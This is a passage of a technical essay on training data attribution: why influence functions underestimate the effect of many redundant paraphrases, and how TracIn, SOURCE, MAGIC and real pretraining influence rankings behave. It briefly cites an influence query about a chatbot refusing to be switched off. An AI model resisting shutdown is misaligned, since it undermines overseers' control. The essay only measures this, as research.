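Real paraphrases differ in wording, and ridge regression can show roughly how much that matters. As in the earlier calculation for finetuning, give each document a shared part of length 1 and a wording part of length 20, with every document's wording pointing in its own direction. Every target is 1, and λ is still 1. After training on m such documents, the model's prediction for a new paraphrase works out as

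m / (m + 401)

The total effect of 300 paraphrases is 0.43. Removing one of them lowers it by about 0.0008, and multiplying that by 300 gives 0.245, or 57% of the true effect. With 300 identical copies that lack the wording part, the same sum would capture only 0.3% of the effect. Differences in wording therefore make documents much less redundant, because each new phrasing helps the model separate the fact from its wording.

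The influence function does far worse here than exact retraining. Its total for the 300 paraphrases is 0.0006, about 700 times too small. The model fits every training document almost perfectly, mostly by relying on that document's peculiar wording, so the error and gradient for each document are tiny. The formula therefore assigns each document very little influence. A better approximation of the leave-one-out effect would help a great deal in this case.

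So a low total can have two causes. The remaining documents may make up for the missing one, in which case its leave-one-out effect really is small. Or the model may have memorized the document, in which case the score may underestimate the effect.

Language models can plausibly run into either problem, because the usual loss gives weak gradients at tokens the model predicts confidently. Yu and colleagues show that at a token with probability p, the gradient of this loss is 1 − p times the gradient of a loss based on log-odds. The gradient is equally small whether the model is confident because of other documents or because it memorized this one.

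Dropping this factor helped raise their recall. But where the confidence comes from other documents, the larger scores are more useful because they no longer estimate the effect of removing one document.

### Leave-one-out as the wrong question

When documents are redundant, how closely an attribution method's scores match exact leave-one-out retraining is a poor measure of its quality. *Integrated Influence* (2025) distinguishes the information unique to a training example from the information it shares with others, and notes that removing one example takes away only the unique part.

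In the earlier example of red and blue clusters, nearly every leave-one-out effect is zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same for an idealized learner that needs only one example of each kind of data, if the training set has at least two of each. Ranking documents by these effects leaves them tied, so which ones appear in the top k is arbitrary.

Duplication alone can reduce the effects of individual points to zero. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) describes a small dataset in which three points have nonzero effects until a second copy of the data is added.

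A similar problem arises with repeated facts in a model's prompt, where testing requires no retraining. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines questions about long documents that state the relevant fact more than once. In 41–56% of the cases that a model initially answered correctly, hiding the passage marked as the source left the answer correct, but hiding every copy made it wrong. Hiding only the marked passage would therefore have made it seem unnecessary. The figures don't measure how often this happens with training data, but they show that real documents repeat facts often enough to make one-at-a-time tests misleading.

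Leave-one-out effects are still useful for questions about removing a single document. If the writer of one paraphrase asks a developer to delete it, the developer will want to know whether the model will change, and "hardly at all" is the right answer. That answer is misleading when someone uses it to judge where the behavior came from. Matlin and colleagues make a related distinction between a document's past contribution and its value for further training, since data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it.

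Other definitions of credit avoid the zeros. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits each document with the improvement from adding it, averaged over every order in which the documents could be added. In the proof about kinds of data, the examples of one kind share its value equally. In the saturation example, if the 300 paraphrases are the only documents being credited, each would get 0.998/300, or about 0.0033. That is 66 times its leave-one-out effect, and the shares add up to the effect of removing the group.

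Even so, an unrelated document with an effect of 0.01 would rank above every paraphrase. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* shows the same pattern in clusters of colored points, where points in larger clusters get smaller Shapley values. When influence is spread thinly across many documents, a fair division of credit gives each one only a small share, so top-k attribution can still miss the group.

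### When adding the scores is good enough

The linear estimate can still be useful. For copies in ridge regression, its error depends only on mh. If mh is 0.1, the estimated total is 10% too small, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

A group is small in this sense if it supplies only a small part of the curvature in its own direction, and the number of documents matters much less. In a corpus of a billion documents, three hundred paraphrases may be nearly all the training text about Pangolin, which would make them a very large group by this measure. A random group of three hundred is small because removing it leaves plenty of similar documents behind. Koh and colleagues therefore expect small errors for random groups and larger ones for groups whose members have something in common, which are usually the groups researchers care about.

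Strong regularization also reduces the error. For copies of one point, Koh and colleagues bound the missing factor by 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the loss before adding the penalty. The example with 99 copies reaches this bound, with a factor of 100. Raising λ from 1 to 99 would reduce the factor to 2, but the model would then predict 0.5 for a target of 1. The model would depend less on any one group partly because it had learned less from that group.

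Adding up single-document effects also works better when the documents overlap little. Hu and colleagues measure overlap in linear regression by cross-leverage, which is how far the prediction for one point moves when another point's target changes. If all the cross-leverages in a group are zero, the exact leave-one-out effects add up to the group's effect. The influence scores may still be too small because each omits a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage. That error is in the single-document estimates, and exact retraining without each document would correct it.

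Without such conditions, even the sign of the total is unreliable. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the influence estimate for some groups had the opposite sign from a more accurate approximation.

However, researchers often need only the right order. If the totals for several groups are all three times too small, they still show which group matters most. Summing the scores within each group corrects the ranking when the competing groups' scores are wrong by similar factors, or when the documents contribute independently and each score is roughly right but too small to notice. The coin flips in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment are an example of the second case, at least for an ideal reasoner.

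Ranking groups of documents by their summed individual effects fails when one group is much more redundant than the others. In the saturation example, the effects of the 300 paraphrases add up to 0.015, but removing all of them changes the behavior by 0.998. Ten unrelated documents with independent effects of 0.002 each rank higher because their effects add up to 0.02, although removing them changes the behavior by only that amount.

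Evidence from small models is mixed on how often this happens in practice. Koh and colleagues found that summed scores put groups in nearly the right order on several real datasets, but Heo and colleagues, who deliberately built groups of similar examples, found almost no correlation in some tests. A method's success on random groups is therefore weak evidence that it would detect 300 paraphrases of one description.

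## Models never trained to a minimum, and randomness between runs

Language models never reach the minimum that the influence formula assumes. Developers stop training when the compute budget runs out, or earlier to avoid overfitting, and a large model trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. If training continued on the same documents, the model would keep changing.

The formula also assumes only one minimum. A large network has many, connected by directions in which the loss is flat. The Hessian then has no inverse, and the random starting parameters and the order of the documents affect where training ends. Retraining without a document gives a somewhat different model each time, and much of the difference from the original model may have nothing to do with the document.

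These faults make every influence score less accurate. They explain missed groups only if they lower the scores of many similar documents more than those of other documents.

### Five differences between retraining and an influence score

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the discrepancy between the influence estimate and full retraining without one training example into five parts. The paper starts from full retraining and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the influence estimate.

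The first is the warm-start gap. Full retraining starts from the original random parameters, while an influence function starts from the trained parameters and estimates how they would move. Both end in the same place if there is only one minimum, but they can end far apart if there are many. For example, a model with a single weight that starts at zero, trained without regularization on 99 copies of a point with feature 1 and target 1, predicts 1. Retrained from scratch without the copies, it predicts 0. But if training continues from the trained model without them, nothing in the data changes the weight, so the prediction stays at 1 and removing the whole group appears to have no effect.

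Replacing the 99 copies with one would give the same result, so the warm-start gap does not penalize groups as such. It hides anything that the model has learned thoroughly and that no other document contradicts. But models often learn something thoroughly through repetition, so the gap is likely to hide a description that appears in 300 wordings.

The proximity gap comes from damping. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. This shrinks scores most in directions where the data supply little curvature. For example, if each document supplies one unit of curvature in its own direction and λ is 100, a document that is alone in its direction keeps about 1% of its undamped score, while each of 300 paraphrases that share a direction keeps 75%. Damping therefore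 lowers the scores of isolated documents more, and if anything moves the paraphrases up the ranking.

The non-convergence gap arises because a model that has not reached a minimum would change with further training even if no document were removed. Bae and colleagues regard this extra change as a nuisance, and think influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining because they leave it out. The gap is not specific to documents that repeat one another.

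The last two parts are errors in the calculation. Linearization error comes from replacing the curved response to a document's removal with a straight line. Solver error comes from applying the inverse Hessian only approximately. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) addresses solver error, which affects all documents, but even a perfect solver would produce additive scores.

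Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on tasks from regression to language modeling. The first three were the largest, and for most networks the remaining two, both errors, were at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer transformer trained for ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five.

Those figures are for removing one example. When the team removed a growing percentage of a small image classifier's training data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also rose. They measured both as distances between the networks' outputs, and removing more data also changes those outputs more, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the estimate misses a larger share of the effect. It can miss a larger share, as in the ridge regression example with copies, where the straight-line estimate misses 99% of the group's effect.

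### The question that influence functions answer

Because the first three gaps dominate, Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θₛ for the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) · Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

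with ε = −1/n when document z is removed. The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training documents. If yₛ stands for the trained model's outputs on document i, and y for the new outputs, then Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ = loss(y) − loss(yₛ) − ∇loss(yₛ) · (y − yₛ)

This is zero when the outputs have not changed. For the usual language-model loss, minimizing it amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. So when ε is zero, the trained model is exactly at the minimum, no matter how early training stopped.

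With ε = −1/n, the second term rewards a higher loss on the removed document, and the third term penalizes moving the parameters. Together, the terms define a local question, which is how the query would change if this particular model had to predict one document a little worse while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to what they are.

The team compared influence estimates with the changes in test loss from full retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF for five networks trained on images of handwritten digits. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

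| Network | Full retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be due to chance. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the PBRF as the quantity their scores approximate.

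The PBRF can capture redundancy within a group of documents if the second term includes all their losses. For m identical copies in ridge regression, with λ equal to the ridge penalty, it gives the full effect, including the factor 1/(1 − mh) that influence functions lack. The redundancy is lost only when the PBRF is approximated linearly. In a language model, however, the PBRF still starts from a network that has already learned the fact and keeps it near that state, so it measures a more local effect than training a network without any of the paraphrases would.

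### What the final checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at some point in training. An influence function computed at the final checkpoint uses each document's gradient at the end of training, even if the gradient was different when the model trained on that document. Suppose that 300 paraphrases are scattered through a single pass over the data. As on the saturation curve, most of the learning comes from the first few, but at the final checkpoint their gradients are as small as those of the rest. This fault particularly affects thinly spread influence, because the repetition itself makes the gradients shrink.

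The final checkpoint also contains no record of the order of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Training on "dog" improved its answers about "sparrow" during the first stage, since both are animals, but made them worse during the second. Removing an example for only a short window of training had the largest effect in the window where the team's influence measure had peaked for that example.

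Order matters even more when training has separate stages. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that influence functions can only merge the data from both stages and treat the final parameters as optimal for all of it, although the model may have partly forgotten the first stage. The Pangolin models that trained on descriptions and then went through reinforcement learning are an example.

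Grosse and colleagues also expected their method to miss the formation of new internal mechanisms. One such mechanism is the induction circuit, which a language model uses to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in its context. Lee and colleagues followed its development in Pythia, a family of open models. The influence of repeated-pattern tokens on one another began to change about 128 steps into training, grew until roughly step 30,000, and then fell. Extra weight on these tokens sped up the circuit's formation much more when it was added just as the circuit began to form than when it was added earlier.

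Repeated sequences occur in nearly all text, so influence on this circuit may be spread about as thinly as it can be. Once the circuit exists, removing any one document should make almost no difference, which leaves little influence to measure at the final checkpoint.

### Methods that follow training

TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up influence over several checkpoints. A document's score is

Σₖ ηₖ · ∇f(θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

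where θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Each term estimates how much a step on the document moved the query at that moment. (With f as a log-probability, the sign needs reversing for a helpful document to score positively.) The method needs a gradient for every document at every checkpoint but no Hessian.

TracIn ignores how later training alters the change made by an earlier step, so its scores are only loosely related to the results of retraining. For redundant documents this is partly an advantage. If TracIn's terms were summed over every training step, the scores of all documents would add up to approximately the whole change in the query during training. On the saturation curve, the scores of 300 paraphrases read one after another would add up to nearly the full effect of removing them, which the leave-one-out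 effects almost entirely miss. Most of that total would come from the early paraphrases. In practice TracIn uses only a few checkpoints, and if the model learned the fact before the first of them, the scores miss most of that total. Each paraphrase's score would still be small, so someone would have to add them up to see the combined effect.

Unrolled differentiation keeps track of later training. It differentiates the final parameters through every update, so it does not need the model to have converged. But it has to store all the intermediate parameters, and the largest model to which Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of anyone applying it exactly had 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. In a direction with curvature σ, the fraction of an earlier change that survives a segment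 of K steps is about

exp(−η · K · σ)

With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps of later training erase almost all of an early document's effect in steep directions, where the curvature is 1, but preserve 99% of it in flat directions, where the curvature is 0.001. With a single segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps, so the damping here is 0.1.

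SOURCE takes as much compute as running influence functions once per checkpoint, and Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints. They tested it on networks of up to 120 million parameters with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). This score is the rank correlation between the actual results of retraining the model on many random subsets of the data and the results predicted by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset. SOURCE beat the other methods on nearly every task. On networks trained for only three epochs on noisy data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, while SOURCE still did best.

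Following each step of training matters less for models that train for longer. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that if training settles into a local minimum with ever smaller steps, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function, except for a component in flat directions. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training.

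*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. The method fixes the starting parameters and the data order, then works backward through the whole training run to find how a small change in each example's weight would affect the model's result on the query. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one such calculation can predict the effect of removing any subset. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model finetuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

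For each query, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. The 80 queries that Ruis and colleagues studied would take as much compute as 240 to 400 training runs. MAGIC also requires the result of training to vary smoothly with the data weights. An easy way to achieve this is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but then the method cannot trace anything learned in those steps to training documents.

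MAGIC removes nearly every fault described so far in this section, but it still uses a linear approximation to predict the effect of removing documents. On the saturation curve, even the exact derivative captures less than 2% of the effect of removing all 300 paraphrases. MAGIC's predictions also became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped up to 20% of the data, which they attributed to curvature in how the model responds to the data weights.

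A method can have a near-perfect LDS and still miss the group completely. Removing a random 1% of the corpus takes out about 3 of the 300 paraphrases and leaves about 297. Even the random halves that Bae, Lin and colleagues used for most of their tests would leave about 150, enough to keep the behavior at 95% of its strength on that curve.

Lee and colleagues instead study when data matter during training. They sample many slightly different models around each checkpoint and measure how the losses on two pieces of text rise and fall together. This needs no inverse Hessian and works at any stage of training. In the toy network, retraining without one object at a time gave similar curves over time. That checks the pattern but gives no single accuracy figure to compare with MAGIC's.

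Lee and colleagues warn that when a method adds up influence over training, a document's early help and later harm can cancel out. Ten thousand documents could build a mechanism this way and have totals near zero. Separate scores for each stage of training would show the early peak. They also average influence over classes of tokens, such as opening brackets or repeated patterns, so they come closer to scoring groups than TracIn, SOURCE or MAGIC, which score each document and add up the scores. But they chose the classes in advance, and averaging still adds up individual scores.

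### Training as a random draw

MAGIC avoids randomness by studying one particular run, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat randomness as part of what attribution should explain. In their distributional attribution, training on a dataset draws a model from a probability distribution, and a document's influence is how much removing it changes that distribution. One can measure the change by comparing the means of the two distributions, as most methods implicitly do, by comparing their variances, or by computing a distance between the whole distributions.

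Which document ranks first can depend on whether the ranking measures the average effect or the variation between runs. In a small regression example, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A ranking by average effect would undervalue the second point. It could also undervalue a group of documents that makes a behavior reliable when it would otherwise appear in only some runs.

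The distributional view may also explain why influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example barely changes the distribution, so it takes many runs to see any difference. Bae, Lin and colleagues found the same problem in their tests, where every method's LDS dropped sharply when the subsets left out just one example.

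The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose that the query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that removing one document changes it by 0.001. With N runs on the full data and N runs without the document, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.05 · √(2/N)

N must be 20,000 in each arm for the effect to equal two standard errors. An experiment of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 40,000 in each arm.

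Removing 300 such documents together produces a change of 0.3 if their effects add up. With a single run in each arm, the standard error is 0.07, so the group's effect is more than four standard errors. The number of runs needed falls with the square of the group's size. Redundancy would usually make the group even easier to detect, because its effect would then be larger than the sum of the documents' individual effects.

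Noise of this kind disrupts the ranking of small effects more than large ones, although it does not bias the average estimate against thinly spread influence. With 1,000 runs per arm, the standard error would be 0.0022, more than twice the true effect, so the order of the 300 paraphrases would be mostly luck. A document with an effect of 0.05 would still stand out.

Much of the noise cancels if each run without the document is paired with a run that includes it and uses the same starting parameters and data order. At a correlation of 0.99 between paired runs, the number of runs needed per arm would fall from 20,000 to 200. The correlation depends on whether a small change early in training grows or dies away.

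### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 runs

Li, Le and colleagues (*LoRIF*, 2026) used pairing in an unusually thorough test of LoRIF, an influence-function method that stores compressed gradients so that it can answer many queries without recomputing them. They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. Before computing any scores, they chose 50 of the passages at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and batches, except that removing a passage left its batch one item short.

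For each of 487 queries, Li and colleagues averaged the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds, then compared how the two ranked the 50 passages. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores gradients with less compression. The scores therefore contain some information about the effect of removing a single passage, even in a network trained for only three epochs, but they get much of the order wrong. Noise remaining after averaging over 50 seeds probably lowers both correlations. The 95% confidence intervals, about ±0.012, account for the choice of queries but not for the uncertainty from using only 50 passages.

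The conditions were also favorable, because each passage made up about a thousandth of the training data, a far larger share than a document has in a pretraining corpus, and the team averaged the scores over 50 trained models. Most attribution studies of large models have only one. Summing the scores of 300 paraphrases would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 17 for errors that are independent between documents. But scores from a single model all use the same query gradient, so an error in that gradient affects all 300 similarly. Such an error averages out across separately trained models but not across documents, and Bae, Lin and colleagues saw large gains in LDS from using ten models.

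## Influence rankings of real pretraining data

Influence scores are imperfect, but researchers have computed them for millions of documents from real pretraining corpora. These rankings cover behaviors that nobody planted, such as recalling a fact or solving an equation. If a few documents produced an output, their scores should be much higher than the rest, but if thousands contributed, the scores should decline slowly, with much of the total score coming from documents far down the ranking.

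### A heavy tail and a long remainder

Grosse and colleagues published the first such distributions for large language models in 2023. They studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, all weak by today's standards, and scored more than 5 million 512-token sequences from the pretraining data.

For most queries, the 500 highest scores followed a power law. The frequency of scores of size x fell as x^(−α), so very large scores were much more common than in a normal distribution. In a ranking from the top, the score at rank r is then proportional to

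r^(−b), where b = 1/(α − 1)

A large b means that a few sequences dominate. For the chatbot's refusal to be switched off, α was 2.28, so b is 0.78.

The team also added up the positive scores for the 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total, depending on the query. But that 1% is 50,000 of the 5 million sequences, a hundred times as many as the 500 a person might read.

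The share held by those 500 depends on how steeply the scores decline. If the power law continued down to rank 50,000, the top 500 would hold about 31% of the top 1%'s influence with b = 0.78, and about 5% with b = 0.33. Since the top 1% holds 12–52% of all positive influence, the 500 sequences would hold between half a percent and 16% of it. This estimate is rough, partly because the exponent for the refusal comes from the 52-billion-parameter model.

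Grosse and colleagues describe influence as heavy-tailed and also as spread over many sequences. Both can be true because a small fraction of the sequences can account for much of the influence while each one explains little of the output. Similarly, the richest 1% of a country can earn a fifth of its income although no single person earns a noticeable share.

For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. A score of 0.1 means that the sequence makes the output about 11% more likely. The outputs carried far more than 1 nat of information. For example, an output with a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ carries 50 nats, which equals the total score of 500 sequences that score 0.1 each. The team concluded that many sequences had contributed to each output.

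Memorized documents can also have low scores, but a model that had memorized the whole output would give it a probability near 1, so the output would carry almost no information. Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low scores on these queries.

The heavy tail only weakly supports the guess that a few Pangolin paraphrases had most of the influence, because random pretraining sequences differ from one another far more than 300 wordings of the same description do.

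### Noise in the positive scores

The 48–88% of influence attributed to sequences below the top 1% may not all be real. Scores can be negative, and Grosse and colleagues left the negative ones out of the total. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that many sequences raise or lower the output's probability at random and that these effects largely cancel out. Counting only the positive scores would then exaggerate the influence of the lower ranks. For this reason, they suspected that their figures understated how concentrated influence is, and they knew of no good way to correct them.

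If none of the 5 million sequences had any effect and the scores were only normally distributed errors, the top 1% would still account for 6.7% of the positive total. If the errors had somewhat heavier tails (a Laplace distribution), the top 1% would account for almost 10%. The lowest observed share, 12%, is therefore not far above what meaningless scores could produce, although 52% clearly is.

Noise can also hide real concentration. Suppose 5,000 sequences each have an influence of 100 units, and the others have none but receive random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The top 1% would then hold 25% of the positive total. A researcher might conclude that the other 99% held three-quarters of the influence, even though their scores would be only noise.

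Adding the negative scores back into the total doesn't help, because at a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents sum to zero. The influence scores for the whole corpus therefore also sum to zero, however the real influence is distributed.

Adding up positive and negative scores is informative only for a part of the corpus chosen without looking at the scores. If 50,000 sequences on one subject each have an influence of 0.05 units, errors of 1 unit will scatter them throughout the ranking. The share held by the top 1% will hardly change, so the curves for the whole corpus could miss this group entirely. But the group's scores will add up to about 2,500 units, while independent errors alone would typically produce a total of about 224 in either direction.

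### Facts and reasoning

Ruis and colleagues compared factual and reasoning queries, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters that had trained on the same data. Each model received 40 factual queries, such as one about the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning, which involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving linear equations. To compare outputs of different lengths, the team divided each influence score by the number of nats in the output.

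The answers to factual queries often appeared in the 500 highest-ranked documents, but the answers to reasoning queries almost never did. In a blog post about the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues say they began the project expecting to find that the models relied on answers that were already in their training data.

| | 7B, facts | 7B, reasoning | 35B, facts | 35B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
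| Answer in the top 500 | 55% | 7.4% | 30% | 0% |
| Steepness b, correct outputs | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Steepness b, incorrect outputs | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

When Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample, they found answers to individual reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, all in documents outside the top 500. For one query they found the full answer.

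The documents that ranked highly often described a method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Many of these documents recurred across queries, so there were only 18 different ones for the smaller model and 8 for the larger. Reading the top of the ranking was therefore useful here, especially because the team could see which documents recurred.

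Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning queries than on factual ones, and total influence varied less across reasoning queries. Ruis and colleagues took this as a sign that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason, and rely less on each.

However, the 35-billion-parameter model's scores declined more steeply for reasoning queries than for factual ones, so the top documents for reasoning queries held a larger share of the positive influence. The two findings can both be true. If three documents score 10, 9 and 8 for a factual query and another three score 3, 1 and 1 for a reasoning query, the reasoning scores are lower but more concentrated.

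The difference in steepness is small. For correct outputs from the larger model, the top document's score is about 9 times that of the 500th for reasoning, and about 7 times for facts. Both curves are so gentle that the first 50 documents account for only about a fifth of the influence in the top 500.

Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it memorizes it, and so needs a broader set of documents for facts than for reasoning. As evidence, they note that the answer to a factual question often appeared in several of the top 500 documents. If they are right, ordinary facts resemble the Pangolin description in that many documents each supply a little of the same information.

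They also warn that the result for the larger model could be noise. That model's steepest curve was for a question about the slope of a line through two points, and the top-ranked document was about a 1946 lunar eclipse visible from an island in Kiribati. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller one's. They doubt that noise could explain the whole difference, because it should affect facts and reasoning equally, but noise of the same size would distort the weaker reasoning scores more.

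Errors of this kind may affect every part of the ranking. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence came from a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and they left these out of most of the examples they showed. They did not know whether the scores were wrong or the influence was real.

The lower ranks look no more reliable. Ruis and colleagues mention that the top 5% of positively scored documents held about 20% of the positive influence. By the same calculation as before, that share would be about 15% if the scores consisted only of normally distributed errors, and 20% if the errors followed a Laplace distribution, so the shape of this curve is almost no evidence that the documents below the top 5% matter.

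### Correlations across the whole ranking

Ruis and colleagues had a better way to look for a signal in the lower ranks, which was to calculate the correlation between each pair of queries' scores across all 5 million documents. If thousands of documents each help a little with every slope question, the scores for those questions should tend to rise and fall together across documents, even if no single document stands out in the ranking. Independent errors across that many documents would produce correlations of only about 0.0004.

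For the smaller model, the average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32. Some pairs of reasoning queries reached 0.96. Correlations between two factual queries were typically close to zero, averaging 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger.

Similar formatting explains some of the correlation between reasoning queries. Two slope questions both had the answer −22, but the model laid out its steps differently for each, and their correlation was 0.55. Another pair with different numbers but identical steps and layout had a correlation of 0.89.

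To measure how much superficial similarity contributed to the correlations, Ruis and colleagues wrote control queries that resembled the reasoning questions but stated the answer in the prompt. For the smaller model, a control query that gave the slope of a line and then asked for it had an average correlation of 0.05 with the slope questions. For the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions correlated more strongly than any slope question did with any query of another kind. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations passed the same test, and they concluded that mostly superficial similarities explained the correlations for that task.

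These correlations are good evidence that the model treats different slope questions alike, but weaker evidence about the training documents. This is because two queries with nearly identical gradients will produce nearly identical rankings, whether or not the scores predict the effect of removing the documents.

A correlation over millions of documents can also come from a few hundred of them. If 500 documents had the same score for both queries, 100 times the typical size, and all the other scores were independent noise, the correlation would be 0.5. Recalculating it without the highest and lowest scores would show how much comes from the rest of the ranking.

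The two models' rankings were almost uncorrelated. For 36 prompts that both models answered, the correlation between their scores averaged 0.02 and peaked at 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium. Ruis and colleagues infer that the larger model relies on very different data than the smaller one. The models' outputs usually differed too, though they were identical for the Belgian question. Noise specific to each model would also lower the correlation, and that explanation fits better with a 2025 finding by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways.

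### Whole corpora and sparse scores

Both sets of rankings came from samples, which can easily leave out a small group of documents. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their models might reason from rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, because the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant and the correlations did not extend to the control queries.

Scoring a whole corpus removes this uncertainty. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did so in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of over 160 billion tokens. They found that many influential documents state the fact in question, while others make the same answer more likely by reinforcing common names or the kind of answer that usually follows such a question. A reader who checked only for the fact would dismiss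 these other documents, although such general patterns are likely to come from a great many texts.

The more recent *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that influence is extremely concentrated. It estimated the influence of individual documents from the simulated effects of training on many subsets of the data. For pretrained models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, only about 55 documents out of millions had any estimated influence on the typical query.

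This is not evidence against thinly spread influence, because the method assumes that only a few documents matter. It penalizes the total size of the scores, which pushes weak scores to exactly zero. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million examples, and calculated that finding 50 influential examples takes roughly 600 subsets. By the same formula, finding 300 would take over 3,000. When they trained the models further on the 10 to 50 highest-scoring examples, the effect on the query was almost the same as for random examples.

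In a much smaller setting, researchers can measure the whole distribution instead of estimating it. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. For every pair of records, they compared the loss on the first record in models trained on the second with the loss in models that were not. Most records were unique, but 100 of the questions appeared five times, with one word or word fragment changed in each of four answers.

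Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers in records with near-duplicates much more accurately. The largest influence on a unique record was typically 9 times the second largest, compared with 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. A ranking in which no document stands out can therefore indicate that several documents supply the same information. Meeus and colleagues used this pattern to find naturally occurring near-duplicates in a well-known image dataset.

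Their figures probably understate how much influence redundancy hides. Each model saw only about half of the near-duplicates, so a record's measured influence is an average over cases where few or none of the others were present. If a model were trained on all five, removing one from its training data would probably have a smaller effect.

### Indirect evidence for grammar

Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Ruis and colleagues retrained a model without the lower-ranked pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues did run a removal check, but on finetuning data. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, went further down the ranking with much smaller models. They trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 points of English grammar.

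The queries were pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The influence score measured how much a training sentence strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical version, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Averaging reduces errors specific to one pair.

Dai and colleagues then set aside direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained the models again. Accuracy on new pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 points of grammar in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for one point of grammar lowered accuracy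 on the others by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

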